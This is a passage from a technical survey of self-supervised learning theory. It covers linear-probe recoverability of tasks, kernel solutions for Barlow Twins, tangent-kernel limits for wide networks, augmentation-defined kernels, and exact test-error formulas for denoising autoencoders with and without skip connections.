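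The exactness limits how general the result is. The task has to be exactly linear in the best representation, and the optimiser has to find the global minimum of the pretraining loss. The dimension $d$ stays fixed while the number of samples grows, which is the opposite of how people use large networks. The loss must also be an average over independent samples, which excludes Barlow Twins. Within these limits, the prediction seems to hold at finite sample sizes. In simulations with a mixture of four Gaussian clusters in 20 dimensions and two unlabelled samples per labelled one, the distribution of the excess risk moved towards the predicted one as the number of samples grew.

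### Which tasks a representation can serve

An encoder $f$ learned without labels cannot suit every task. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to measure which tasks it suits. Let the label $Y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $\eta(x)=\mathbb E[Y\mid x]$ be the best prediction of $Y$ from a single augmented input $x$. Let $B$ be the mean square of the projection of $\eta$ onto the functions that are linear in $f(x)$. $B$ ranges from 0, when a linear probe can recover nothing about the label, to 1, when it can recover the label completely. If the outputs of $f$ have mean zero, the squared error of the best linear probe is $1-B$.

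The paper applies this to an idealised loss that maximises the agreement $\mathbb E[f(x)^\top f(x^+)]$ while keeping the outputs centred, uncorrelated and of variance 1. The optimal encoder consists of the $k$ functions that are most stable across augmentations. In the four-picture graph, these are the eigenvectors after the constant one. Consider three ways to label the pictures:

| Labelling of $a,b,c,d$ | $B$ for $k=1$ | $B$ for $k=2$ |
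|---|---|---|
| Animal: $+,+,-,-$ | 1 | 1 |
| Background: $+,-,+,-$ | 0 | 1 |
| Neither: $+,-,-,+$ | 0 | 0 |

Two augmentations of the same original agree on the third labelling exactly half the time, which is no more than chance, so a loss that rewards agreement does not favour learning it. Similarly, altering the colours in images of faces during training may produce an encoder that represents whether someone is smiling but not their hair colour.

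With few labels, the size of the representation matters too. Suppose a classifier averages the representations of the labelled examples in each class and assigns a new input to the nearer average. For $n_L$ labels split equally between the classes, its expected error is at most

$$1-B+\frac{2(k-B)}{n_L}+\frac{1-B}{1-B+n_LB}.$$

With $B=0.95$ and $n_L=1{,}000$, this is 8% for $k=16$ and 30% for $k=128$. More outputs can only raise $B$, but each one adds noise to the averages.

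Luthra, Bryant and colleagues tested the theory on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. For the most recoverable attributes, $B$ came close to 1 at moderate $k$, while the average over all 40 stayed lower. They also estimated the stable functions from pairs of augmented images alone, then calculated $B$ from each attribute's overlap with those functions. For encoders pretrained on ImageNet, the median difference between the calculated and directly measured values was below 0.05. The theory covers the population optimum and balanced binary tasks. Calculating $B$ also requires labels for the later task, so it cannot be used to choose an encoder when there are none.

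A companion result concerns the shape of the classes. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, point out that spread within a class does no harm unless it lies along the line between the two class averages. Let $\tilde V$ be the variance of a class along that line, divided by the squared distance between the averages. If the averages are known, the probability of mistaking a member of this class for the other is at most

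$$\frac{4\tilde V}{1+4\tilde V}\;\le\;4\tilde V .$$

They trained four kinds of encoder on small ImageNet photographs. During training, $\tilde V$ fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 0.03 and 0.12, while the total spread relative to the distance fell much less. A small $\tilde V$ explains how the $(\pm1,\pm3)$ encoder can be useful despite its large spread, all of which lies in the coordinate the probe ignores. It also explains how one representation can serve several tasks. If two independent tasks both have a small $\tilde V$, and their class averages are similar distances apart, the lines that separate their classes must be almost perpendicular, so the tasks hardly interfere.

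### Lower bounds

The factor of 4 in the last bound cannot be improved if one knows only the variance. Suppose the averages are a distance 1 apart and $\tilde V=0.05$, so that the bound is 16.7%. A class can have exactly this error if five-sixths of its members lie 0.1 beyond their average, away from the other class, and the remaining sixth lie exactly halfway between the averages, where ties may be misclassified. For a normal distribution with the same variance, the error is 1.3%. A better guarantee therefore requires some information about the tails.

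The size of the representation sets another limit, whatever the encoder and however many unlabelled samples it has seen. Take $T$ balanced tasks whose labels are functions of the input and are uncorrelated with one another. Their functions $\eta$ are perpendicular and of length 1, while the functions that a probe can form on $k$ outputs span only $k$ dimensions. The values of $B$ therefore add up to at most $k$, and

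$$\text{average squared error of the best linear probes}\;\ge\;1-\frac kT .$$

If $k=10$ and each of the fifty signs in the earlier example is a task, the average error is at least 0.8, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. So no guarantee can hold for all tasks at once when $k$ is small, and every assumption in this section has to favour some tasks over others.

The limit of Tinati and Tu also gives a lower bound. In the factor model with the numbers above, the average excess risk of maximum likelihood followed by least squares is at least $10/n_L+95/n$ to leading order. This bound applies only to that procedure, and a method that used both data sets together might do better. None of the results above is a minimax lower bound, which would hold for every method that sees $n$ unlabelled and $n_L$ labelled samples.

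The limit of $k/T$ applies equally to networks and kernel methods, so these lower bounds do not separate the two either. In the factor model the best encoder is linear, so a deep network has no advantage over PCA.

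## What kernel models of self-supervised learning learn

To show that hidden layers help, one has to show that an encoder with them outperforms the best encoder without them. The usual baseline is the kernel encoder $f(x)=W\phi(x)$. For some pretraining losses, there is an explicit formula for what this encoder learns.

### The Barlow Twins solution

In the simplified Barlow Twins loss, substituting $W\phi(x)$ for $f(x)$ lets $W$ move outside the average over pairs:

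$$\mathcal L(W)=\lVert W\Gamma W^\top-I\rVert_F^2,\qquad \Gamma=\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i^+)^\top+\phi(x_i^+)\phi(x_i)^\top\big).$$

The cross-moment matrix $\Gamma$ contains everything that the loss uses from the data. Let $\gamma_1\ge\gamma_2\ge\dots$ be its eigenvalues and $u_1,u_2,\dots$ its eigenvectors. With one output, write the single row of $W$ as $\sum_j s_ju_j^\top$. The loss is then zero whenever $\sum_j\gamma_js_j^2=1$, which many choices of $s_j$ satisfy. The choice with the smallest norm puts all the weight on the largest eigenvalue, so that $s_1^2=1/\gamma_1$. For $k$ outputs, the zero-loss solution with the smallest norm is

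$$W^*=Q\begin{bmatrix}u_1^\top/\sqrt{\gamma_1}\\ \vdots\\ u_k^\top/\sqrt{\gamma_k}\end{bmatrix},$$

where $Q$ is any rotation or reflection. The encoder projects $\phi(x)$ onto the top $k$ eigenvectors and rescales each coordinate. This requires $\gamma_k>0$. If $\Gamma$ has fewer than $k$ positive eigenvalues, no $W$ brings the loss to zero.

The autoencoder example, which has two classes in the plane and overall variances of 2 horizontally and 3 vertically, shows how much the learned representation depends on the pairs. We set $\phi(x)=x$ and $k=1$, assume unlimited data, and change only the second member of each pair.

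| Augmentation | $\Gamma$ | Coordinate learned | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add independent noise | $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$ | Vertical | 50% |
| Multiply the vertical coordinate by a uniform random number from 0 to 1 | $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}$ | Horizontal | 84% |
| Reverse the sign of the vertical coordinate | $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-3\end{pmatrix}$ | Horizontal | 84% |

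Noise averages out of $\Gamma$, so the encoder learns the same useless coordinate as a linear autoencoder. Random shrinking halves the vertical entry, which changes the coordinate the encoder learns. An encoder that keeps the vertical coordinate can still reach zero loss then, but its squared norm is $1/1.5 \approx 0.67$ instead of $1/2$. After a sign reversal, it cannot reach zero loss.

Kernel PCA centres the features and then uses the eigenvectors of the average of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$. When both members of every pair are the same, $\Gamma$ equals this average, so Barlow Twins without augmentation is kernel PCA with rescaled coordinates.

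The minimum-norm rule also selects between some encoders that the older theory could not distinguish because their losses are equal. In the 50-sign example of Saunshi and colleagues, suppose that both members of a pair are augmented and that the shrinking factors are uniform. With $\phi(x)=x$, ten eigenvalues of $\Gamma$ equal 1 and the other forty equal $1/4$. For $k=10$, the minimum-norm encoder keeps exactly the ten signs that determine the label. An encoder that keeps ten of the others also reaches zero loss, but its squared norm is 40 instead of 10. If the features are instead the signs of the coordinates, all fifty eigenvalues equal 1 and the rule no longer separates these encoders. The choice of kernel therefore favours some encoders over others, as the choice of network architecture does, and it can favour the wrong ones for the task.

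### Learning one dimension at a time

Whether training finds the minimum-norm solution is a separate question. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved the training equations for what they call an aligned initialisation, in which the right singular vectors of $W$ are the top $k$ eigenvectors of $\Gamma$. At the start, $W$ then has the same form as $W^*$, but with arbitrary positive weights $s_j(0)$ in place of $1/\sqrt{\gamma_j}$. Each weight evolves separately:

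$$\frac{ds_j}{dt}=4\gamma_j s_j\,(1-\gamma_js_j^2).$$

A small $s_j$ stays small until about the time

$$t_j=\frac{-\log\big(\gamma_js_j(0)^2\big)}{8\gamma_j}$$

and then rises quickly to $1/\sqrt{\gamma_j}$. Directions with large eigenvalues come first. In the 50-sign example with $k=50$ and $s_j(0)^2=10^{-6}$, the ten useful signs appear at about $t=1.7$ and the other forty at about $t=7.6$. The loss falls from 50 to 40, stays there, and later falls to 0. Someone who stopped training on the plateau would get an encoder that records almost nothing but the useful signs, although it has fifty outputs.

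Simon and colleagues argue heuristically that training from other small starting weights closely follows an aligned path. *Infinite Width Limits of Self Supervised Neural Networks* still lists convergence to the minimum-norm solution as an open question.

The predicted steps matched the training of a linear model on 500 pairs from CIFAR-10. Simon and colleagues also saw them in deep ResNets trained with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg, most clearly when the initial weights were small. These losses may behave alike because, near zero weights, most common joint-embedding losses reduce to the same form, a quadratic term plus a quartic one. Deep linear networks trained with labels also learn in steps because of their depth. In the kernel model, however, the steps come from the loss, so finding them in a deep network does not show that depth causes them.

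### When a wide network follows the kernel

The results above apply to a neural network if its tangent kernel stays nearly fixed throughout training. The standard argument for this has three steps. Let $R$ be the distance the weights move from their initial values, and $M$ the width of the single hidden layer.

1. Within a distance $R$ of the start, the matrix of second derivatives of each output with respect to the weights has a norm of order $R/\sqrt M$. Wide networks are therefore almost linear in their weights.
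2. The tangent kernel consists of products of first derivatives, so it changes by at most a constant times $R$ times this norm, which is of order $R^2/\sqrt M$.
3. Training ends before the weights have travelled further than some $R$ that does not depend on $M$.

The first two steps hold for any loss, but the third depends on which loss the network minimises. People who studied self-supervised learning with kernels had usually taken it for granted. *Infinite Width Limits of Self Supervised Neural Networks* proves it for the simplified Barlow Twins loss and networks of the form

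$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt M}\sum_{j=1}^M w_j\,\psi(v_j^\top x),$$

where $\psi$ is smooth and bounded with a bounded first derivative, as tanh is. The inputs have length 1, the initial weights are Gaussian, and training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps.

The proof bounds how fast the weights change and how long training takes. Bounding the speed is difficult because the loss contains only products such as $f(x)f(x^+)$. Outputs of 1,000 and 0.001 have a product of 1, so a small loss does not guarantee small outputs. The proof uses a differential inequality to show that the outputs stay bounded up to any fixed time $T$, though the bound may grow exponentially with $T$.

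To bound the time, they make two assumptions about the start of training. The smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel's matrix on the training pairs must be at least some $\lambda_{\min}>0$, and the loss must be at most $1-\rho$ for some $\rho>0$. For networks that are wide enough, the loss then shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\eta t}$ with

$$\eta=\frac{4\lambda_{\min}\big(1-\sqrt{1-\rho}\big)}n .$$

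Neither this rate nor the resulting $R$ depends on $M$, so the kernel changes by order $1/\sqrt M$ before the loss reaches a chosen tolerance.

The theorem gives little guidance on how wide a real network has to be. With $n=1{,}000$, $\lambda_{\min}=0.1$, $\rho=0.5$ and a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, the guaranteed training time is about 92,000. If $R$ grows exponentially with training time, the required width is too large for any computer.

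The assumption on the initial loss is also restrictive. An encoder whose outputs are all close to zero has a loss of about $k$, so for $k\ge2$ the theorem excludes the small starting weights that show the stepwise pattern most clearly. The authors think the assumption is probably unnecessary. They prove that the loss in the linearised model converges exponentially whenever all eigenvalues of $W\Gamma W^\top$ start between 0 and 1, and some small starting weights meet this condition. For wide ReLU networks, rescaling the first layer can bring the initial loss below 1, although the proof for ReLU, which is not smooth, is not fully rigorous.

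Experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are more encouraging than the constants. They used tanh networks with one output and between 10 and 10,000 hidden units, trained on 10 to 1,000 samples without enforcing the condition on the initial loss. With about 1,000 hidden units, the kernel hardly changed for any of the sample sizes. The number of passes through the data needed for convergence was roughly independent of width, and wider networks learned representations closer to those of the kernel model.

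The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, trained with one particular loss. It does not extend to VICReg, and extending it to autoencoders looks harder still, because tangent-kernel approximations typically fail when a network has a narrow bottleneck layer.

### Losses for which the kernel does not stay fixed

Anil, Esser and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *When can we Approximate Wide Contrastive Models with Neural Tangent Kernels*, showed that the third step can fail. Their example is the contrastive loss

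$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i)\big(f(x_i^-)-f(x_i^+)\big)$$

with one-dimensional inputs and outputs and a linear activation. The network is then $f(x)=ax$ with $a=\frac1{\sqrt M}\sum_jw_jv_j$. If $c>0$ is the average of $x_i(x_i^+-x_i^-)$, the loss is $-ca^2$, which has no minimum.

A short calculation shows what happens. The tangent kernel is $s\,xx'$, where $s=\frac1M\sum_j(w_j^2+v_j^2)$ starts near 2, and training obeys

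$$\frac{da}{dt}=2c\,s\,a,\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=\frac{8c\,a^2}{M}.$$

At first $a^2/M$ is tiny, so the kernel barely changes while $a$ grows exponentially. When $a^2$ becomes comparable to $M$, the kernel starts to grow, and both become infinite at about time $\frac1{8c}\log(4M/a_0^2)$, where $a_0$ is the initial value of $a$. For $c=a_0=1$, this time is 1.3 at a width of 10,000 and 1.9 at a width of one million, so extra width delays the divergence slightly but doesn't prevent it. Anil and colleagues prove that on a suitable data set the divergence happens before time $\log M$ with probability at least $1-25/\sqrt M$.

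This loss is simpler than those used in practice, and the result does not show that every loss based on inner products behaves this way. However, the kernel of a ReLU network trained with this loss on 1,000 MNIST images also diverged after a few epochs.

Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the outputs, so scaling up the weights no longer lowers the loss. For such losses, including SimCLR's, Anil and colleagues prove that the kernel of a network of width $M$ changes by at most order $M^{-1/6}(\log M)^3$ during the first $M^{1/6}$ steps of gradient descent. At a width of one million, the theorem covers ten steps. With its constant set to 1, the bound is about 264 at that width and drops below 1 only at widths of around $10^{34}$. In their MNIST simulations, the change shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt M$. It stayed small for much longer than the theorem covers, including in networks with three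 hidden layers, but nobody has proved that it stays small until training converges.

Even a fixed kernel would not give a formula for what SimCLR learns. With labels and squared loss, a fixed kernel reduces training to kernel regression, which has a known solution. For cosine-based losses, Anil and colleagues derive the training equations but no closed-form solution. If they force the output weights to be orthogonal and modify the loss, minimising it for a fixed hidden layer is PCA on an $M\times M$ matrix. During training, this matrix changes by only order $t/\sqrt M$ in $t$ steps. It is not known whether full training, in which the output weights and the matrix change together, ends at the PCA solution.

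### How many samples a kernel encoder needs

In their 2023 paper, Esser and colleagues bound the generalisation gap for kernel encoders in which the norm of $W$ is at most some $\omega$. Their bound for the spectral contrastive loss, in the form given in the 2025 survey, says that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss on new pairs exceeds the training loss by at most order

$$\omega^3\nu^2\sqrt{\frac{k+\omega^2\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

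where $\nu$ is the largest value of $\kappa(x,x)$. Some limit on the norm is necessary. With no more than $k$ training samples, a flexible encoder can send each sample and its positive to their own axis and then stretch the outputs without end, which drives the training loss to $-\infty$.

The cube of $\omega$ makes the bound large. Suppose that $\kappa(x,x)=1$ for every input, as with a Gaussian kernel, and that the $k$ outputs are uncorrelated with a mean square of 1. The features then have a total mean square of 1, spread over at least $k$ directions. The norm of $W$ is smallest when the total is split equally among $k$ directions. Each direction then has a mean square of $1/k$, and the corresponding row of $W$ needs a squared length of $k$. Since $W$ has $k$ rows, its norm is at least $k$.

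In the best case such an encoder has a spectral contrastive loss of $-k$, while a collapsed encoder can reach $-1$. To rule out collapse, the bound must be smaller than $k-1$. With $\delta=0.05$ and the hidden constant set to 1, this requires about 3.8 million samples for $k=10$ and 13 trillion for $k=128$. The bound avoids counting a network's weights, but the sample size it requires is no closer to being usable.

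For Barlow Twins, *Infinite Width Limits of Self Supervised Neural Networks* gives a corresponding bound with a faster rate. The bound is three times the training loss plus terms that vanish as $n$ grows, the most informative of which is $3B^4\hat V/n$. Here $B$ bounds how much $W$ can stretch a vector, and $\hat V$, which can be calculated from kernel values, measures how much the contributions of single pairs to $\Gamma$ vary. The rate is $1/n$ because the loss squares the error in $\Gamma$, and that error is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The bound does not use the formula for $W^*$, so according to the paper, studying how the top eigenvectors of $\Gamma$ respond to sampling error should give a tighter result.

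The kernel autoencoder of Esser and colleagues also has a bound on its generalisation gap. One term of the bound shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to factors for the norm of the decoder and the kernel. A second term, for the penalty on the weights, does not shrink with $n$.

The number of augmentations per sample affects $\Gamma$ too. Libo Feigin, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning*, cite a kernel analysis of VICReg by Cabannes and colleagues (2023) for the finding that more data is always better than more augmentations. One can see a reason for this by splitting the variance of the estimated $\Gamma$. If $V_o$ is the part due to the choice of originals and $V_a$ the part due to the random augmentation, then $n$ originals with $q$ independent augmented pairs each give a variance of

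$$\frac1n\left(V_o+\frac{V_a}q\right).$$

Extra augmentations reduce only the second part. With a million pairs in total and $V_o=V_a$, using 10,000 originals a hundred times each gives about 50 times the variance of using a million originals once each. When no more originals are available, extra augmentations still reduce the variance, but not below $V_o/n$.

### What the augmentation contributes

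The augmentations also define a kernel that doesn't depend on the choice of features or network. Its value at $x$ and $x'$ is the probability of seeing them as a positive pair divided by the probability of seeing them as two unrelated inputs. In the first of the four-picture examples, with dogs $a$ and $b$ and cats $c$ and $d$, this ratio is 2 for $a$ with itself, 1.6 for $a$ with $b$, 0.4 for $a$ with $c$, and 0 for $a$ with $d$. The ratio is a valid kernel, and its eigenfunctions are those of the augmentation graph.

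A function has a small norm in the corresponding RKHS if it changes little between augmentations of the same original. The squared norm is 1.25 for the labelling that separates dogs from cats and 5 for the one that separates the backgrounds. The third labelling, on which augmented pairs agree only half the time, is not in the space. According to Libo Feigin and colleagues, *Understanding Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning via RKHS Approximation and Regression* (2023) assumes that the target functions lie in the Hilbert space that the augmentation defines, and derives generalisation bounds for self-supervised learning. This assumption concerns the task and the augmentation, not the architecture.

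Libo Feigin and colleagues reverse the usual question. They fix a target representation $f^*$ and ask which augmentation would make a kernel encoder learn it. Suppose that each output of $f^*$ is a weighted sum of the kernel values $\kappa(x_i,x)$ on the training points. Write $\Phi=[\phi(x_1),\dots,\phi(x_n)]$, so that $f^*(x)=C\,\Phi^\top\phi(x)$ for some $k\times n$ matrix $C$, and let $K=\Phi^\top\Phi$ be the matrix of kernel values. The augmentation acts on the features. It leaves $\phi(x)$ alone with probability one half, and otherwise replaces it with $P\phi(x)$, where

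$$P=\Phi C^\top\big(CKC^\top\big)^{-1}C\,\Phi^\top$$

projects onto the $k$ directions that the target uses.

The VICReg loss penalises any difference between $W\phi(x_i)$ and $WP\phi(x_i)$. If the two agree on all the training data, a minimum-norm $W$ must satisfy $W=WP$, so its rows are combinations of the target's directions and $f$ is a linear function of $f^*$. The rest of the loss prevents collapse, which makes this linear function invertible. A linear probe therefore does as well on $f$ as on $f^*$. The proof requires that $K$ has full rank, which holds for a Gaussian kernel and distinct points, and that no output of $f^*$ is redundant on the data. The same augmentation works for a version of the spectral contrastive loss, and a different one works for Barlow Twins.

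The target $f^*$ can even be a function that equals $+1$ or $-1$ on each training point according to its class, or according to a coin flip. Since $K$ has full rank, some $C$ produces these values. Pretraining with the matching augmentation then gives an encoder whose output takes two values on the training points, and one labelled point for each value is enough to recover all the other labels. Building this augmentation requires every training label, although the pretraining loss contains none.

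Augmentations used in practice are far less informative than that, but some are more informative than others, as rotation and masking showed in the two-disc simulation. If a network trained with a well-chosen augmentation beats a kernel method trained without one, part of its advantage comes from the choice of augmentation. A comparison should at least train both models on the same pairs.

The best augmentation depends on the kernel, so training a kernel encoder and a deep network on the same augmented pairs may not give a fair comparison. Libo Feigin and colleagues took the output of a pretrained ResNet50 on MNIST digits as their target and computed the augmented images that different kernels would need to learn it. The images differed visibly between kernels and did not resemble crops or rotations. Researchers have spent years selecting augmentations that work well with deep networks, and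 a kernel encoder that does poorly with them might do better with others.

These augmented images are approximations, since a point in feature space may not correspond to any image. The construction also starts from an existing representation, so it doesn't provide a way to find a good augmentation for a new task. But it shows that augmented data need not look like real data or be especially varied. This agrees with an experiment by Moutakanni and colleagues (2024), cited in the same paper, in which cropping alone was enough to learn state-of-the-art representations given sufficient data.

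### Kernel and network encoders compared

Few experiments compare kernel encoders directly with neural networks, and those that do are small. In 2023, Esser and colleagues trained kernel encoders and networks with one hidden layer on similar losses, then classified the learned representations with nearest neighbours or a support vector machine. The kernel encoders did at least as well as the networks on CIFAR-10 and on 500 images from two classes of MNIST. The paper shows the accuracies only in charts.

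They also compared how well kernel and neural-network autoencoders remove noise from 225 images drawn from five classes each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The kernel autoencoder had a lower squared error than the network on all three. The choice of kernel made little difference to this error but mattered much more for classification. With half the points unlabelled, 5% labelled and $k=2$, at least one learned representation beat the original features on each of four small data sets, but the kernel that produced it varied.

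Using a few hundred images and one hidden layer favours the kernel. A network trained only on the small labelled set failed, most likely because it overfitted. The results show that pretraining without labels can be useful even when the model is not a neural network, but they do not cover deep networks trained on millions of images.

Anil and colleagues compared a fully trained network with one whose hidden layer stays at its random starting values. They fitted the second network's output layer by PCA on MNIST, and a linear classifier did about as well on its representation as on the first network's. This is expected where the theory of wide networks holds, because the hidden layer then contributes little beyond its random features.

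The size of the kernel matrix makes larger comparisons difficult. The exact Barlow Twins solution needs kernel values between all $2n$ members of the training pairs. For a million pairs, that is $4\times10^{12}$ numbers, or 16 terabytes at four bytes each. Random features avoid storing this matrix by approximating the kernel with a finite list of fixed nonlinear functions. The method is then equivalent to a network with a frozen hidden layer, and Esser and colleagues suggest that fully trained deep networks may be better for large data sets.

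## Exact error formulas for denoising and masked autoencoders

Most of the guarantees so far are upper bounds, but for linear autoencoders theorists can often calculate the exact error on new data. They let $n$ and $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio, whereas Tinati and Tu's exact limit keeps $d$ fixed.

Reconstruction is easier to analyse than joint embedding because the correct output is known in advance. With a linear encoder $f(x)=W_1x$ and a linear decoder $g(h)=W_2h$, training is a least-squares regression in which the product $W_2W_1$ has rank at most $k$. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^\top$, for any rotation $Q$, leaves this product unchanged. The test error is also a squared error, and random-matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of large noisy data matrices, gives the averages needed to calculate it. In joint embedding, both vectors being compared depend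 on the encoder. The Barlow Twins minimiser has a formula, but the results on its loss on new data are still bounds.

Outside the linear case, the results for reconstruction are also upper bounds rather than exact formulas. *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising* (2026) proves such a bound for nonlinear networks and data on a curved low-dimensional surface. Even in the linear case, most of the exact formulas give the reconstruction error, which can be small even when a probe on the learned representation performs poorly.

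### The linear autoencoder

The linear autoencoder finds the PCA subspace because its output $W_2W_1X$ has rank at most $k$, where the columns of $X$ are the $n$ samples. By the Eckart–Young theorem of 1936, the closest such matrix to $X$ keeps the $k$ largest singular values of $X$ and drops the others. The training error is the sum of the variances along the dropped directions. If the variances are 5, 3 and 1, an autoencoder with $k=1$ has an error of 4.

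With many dimensions, the principal directions of a sample can be far from those of the population. Theorists study this with a spike, a single hidden direction in which the data differ from pure noise. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in every direction and the spike adds $\beta$ along a unit vector $v$. PCA achieves weak recovery if the alignment between its first direction and $v$, measured by the absolute cosine of the angle between them, stays above zero as $d$ grows. This happens when

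$$\frac nd>\frac1{\beta^2},$$

a threshold named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. For $\beta=1/2$ and $d=1{,}000$, it is 4,000 samples. Below the threshold, the alignment tends to zero, so PCA learns essentially nothing about the spike.

### Denoising through a bottleneck

Write $X+A$ for the inputs of a denoising autoencoder, where $X$ is the clean data and $A$ the noise. Ham, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections*, solve the linear case for $d>n$. Among all the products $W_2W_1$ that minimise the training loss, the one with the smallest norm is

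$$W^*=X_k\,(X+A)^\dagger,$$

where $X_k$ is the closest matrix to $X$ of rank $k$ and $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse. With more dimensions than samples, the noisy inputs are linearly independent, so $W^*$ can send each of them exactly to its column of $X_k$. The noise then adds nothing to the training error, though it does add to the error on new inputs.

The formula for that error assumes that the clean data lie in a subspace of dimension $r$, much smaller than $n$ and $d$, and that the test data lie in the same subspace. The singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_r$ of $X$ must be of comparable size. Each entry of the noise is normal with variance $\eta^2/d$. Let $s_i=\sigma_i^2/\eta^2$, and let $\ell_i$ be the mean square of the test data along the $i$-th principal direction. If training and test noise are equally strong and $d\ge n+r$, the expected squared error on a new input is

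$$\underbrace{\sum_{i\le k}\frac{\ell_i}{(1+s_i)^2}+\sum_{i>k}\ell_i}_{\text{bias}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{\eta^2}{d-n}\sum_{i\le k}\frac{s_i}{1+s_i}}_{\text{variance}},$$

up to terms that are small compared with $1/d$. Bias here is the error that the trained network makes on clean inputs. Widening the bottleneck by one unit moves a direction from the second sum to the first, which lowers the bias, but it adds a term to the variance.

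Suppose $n=1{,}000$, $\eta=1$ and there are two signal directions, with $\sigma_1^2=9$ and $\sigma_2^2=1$. If the test data resemble the training data, then $\ell_1=0.009$ and $\ell_2=0.001$, and a model that always outputs zero has an error of 0.010.

| Input dimension $d$ | Error for $k=1$ | Error for $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 0.0101 | 0.0143 |
| 2,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0017 |
| 10,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0005 |

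The narrower bottleneck is better at $d=1{,}100$ and the wider one at $d=2{,}000$. At $d=1{,}100$ both networks have a higher error than a predictor that always outputs zero, because $1/(d-n)$ makes the variance grow sharply as $d/n$ approaches 1. The pseudo-inverse divides by the singular values of the noisy data, and the smallest approaches zero when the data matrix is nearly square.

Supervised models show a similar peak, usually where they first fit the training data exactly. Here the peak appears even for $k<r$, when an exact fit is impossible. Denoising with PCA avoids the peak by discarding the small singular values of the noisy input. The trained network instead selects directions of the clean output, so the small singular values stay in the pseudo-inverse.

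The error falls from $d=2{,}000$ to $d=10{,}000$ partly because the model keeps the total noise strength at $\eta^2$ as $d$ grows, which makes each coordinate less noisy. The fall alone therefore does not show that larger inputs are easier to denoise.

Ham and colleagues compared the formula with experiments on CIFAR-10 images reduced to rank 100. The measured errors followed the theoretical curves, including the peak. The best $k$ again depended on $d/n$, and increasing $k$ and $d$ together produced a second peak at $d>n$.

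### What a skip connection adds

A skip connection adds the noisy input to the output, so the output becomes $(W_2W_1+I)(x+a)$. To return $x$, the trained part $W_2W_1$ must predict $-a$, the negative of the noise. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are also commonly trained to predict noise.

In Ham and colleagues' formula for this network, the part of the variance containing $1/(d-n)$ has an extra factor of $1/d$, so the peak is much lower. They trace this to the small singular values of the noisy data. In a simplified model with one signal direction, they prove that the matching singular vectors overlap with the leading noise directions about $d$ times less than with the signal.

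A skip connection can flatten the error curve and still raise the error. The largest term in the error with a skip connection is $\eta^2(1-k/d)$, because a trained part of rank $k$ can remove noise from only $k$ directions. In the example above, this term is 0.999 at $d=2{,}000$ and $k=2$, while the total error without the skip connection is 0.0017. A skip connection lowers the error when the bottleneck would otherwise remove more signal than noise.

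Cui and Zdeborová (2023), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Denoising Autoencoders*, study data of that kind. Their inputs come from a few clusters and vary in all $d$ directions within each one. The network receives $\tilde x=\sqrt{1-\Delta}\,x+\sqrt\Delta\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is standard normal noise, and returns

$$b\,\tilde x+\frac1{\sqrt d}\,w^\top\psi\!\left(\frac{w\tilde x}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

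The encoder and decoder share the weights $w$, $\psi$ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, and $b$ is the learned strength of the skip connection. The number of hidden units stays fixed while $n$ and $d$ grow.

Cui and Zdeborová derive the test error with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives correct answers but is not rigorous, so they state their main result as a conjecture. The formula closely matches simulations at $d=700$. It also closely matches experiments on the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST and on pictures of boots and shoes when it uses the measured mean and covariance of each class.

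If $\bar v$ is the average variance per coordinate within clusters, removing the skip connection raises the error per coordinate by

$$\frac{\bar v^2(1-\Delta)}{\bar v(1-\Delta)+\Delta}.$$

With $\bar v=0.09$, $\Delta=0.2$ and $d=700$, this adds about 16.7 to the error, to which within-cluster variation alone could contribute at most about 63. Without the skip connection, the network does almost exactly as well as PCA. Given a handwritten 7 with a horizontal bar, it returned the average 7, without the bar.

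The network's large advantage over PCA comes from a linear operation, multiplying the noisy input by a single number $b$. The expression above equals the variance recovered with the best $b$. The hidden units change the error by an amount that stays bounded as $d$ grows. Nonlinearity helps with this smaller part, where a tanh unit did better than a linear one. At high noise levels, the full network overfitted and did worse than rescaling alone, though stronger weight decay reduced the problem.

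### Why masking favours correlations

Masking changes more than the amount of noise. It also changes which directions lower the loss. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, show this for a linear autoencoder with one hidden unit whose encoder and decoder share the weights $w$. Let the data have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and write $w=\sqrt a\,u$ with $u$ of length 1. For plain reconstruction,

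$$\mathbb E\,\lVert x-w\,w^\top x\rVert^2=\operatorname{tr}\Sigma-(2a-a^2)\,u^\top\Sigma u .$$

The best $a$ is 1, and the best $u$ is the direction with the largest total variance, as in PCA.

In masked prediction, each coordinate is hidden with probability $\rho$, independently of the others. Set $\chi_i=1$ if coordinate $i$ is hidden and 0 if it is visible. The encoder receives only the visible coordinates, and the loss counts only the hidden ones:

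$$\mathbb E\sum_i\chi_i\Big(x_i-w_i\sum_j(1-\chi_j)\,w_jx_j\Big)^2 .$$

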